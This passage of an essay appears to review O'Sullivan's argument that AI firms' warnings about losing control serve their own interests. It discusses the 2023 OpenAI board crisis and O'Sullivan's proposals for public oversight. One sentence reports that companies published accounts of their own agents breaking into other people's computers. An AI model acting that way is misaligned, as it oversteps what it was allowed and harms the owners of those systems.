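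O'Sullivan cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as evidence. The board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way to profit when the two conflict. The episode does show that a board with formal authority over an AI company couldn't use it. That is a failure of human control, even if nobody involved was thinking about rogue AI.

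But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, which is a real danger. Turing, Wiener and Good worried about controlling machines decades before anyone could sell a chatbot, and many researchers with nothing to sell worry now. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why companies would publish embarrassing accounts of their own agents breaking into other people's computers. Such accounts could serve to advertise how powerful the agents are, but if both disclosure and silence count as evidence of self-interest, that explanation is very hard to test.

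O'Sullivan is more persuasive about inevitability. Executives who say that nobody can stop AI are describing something they are doing themselves, and, as in the race between developers, believing them can help make the claim true. He is also right that attention to future risks can distract from present ones, though it doesn't have to. Someone who audits warehouse management software today is practising a skill that people will need for more capable systems.

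O'Sullivan's own proposals would help against all three routes. He wants workers to have a say in the systems that manage them, developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and countries to agree on limits to the most dangerous research. People who fear a loss of control ask for much the same things. The main difference is that O'Sullivan wants the public to decide, and he thinks companies issue their warnings to keep that power for themselves.
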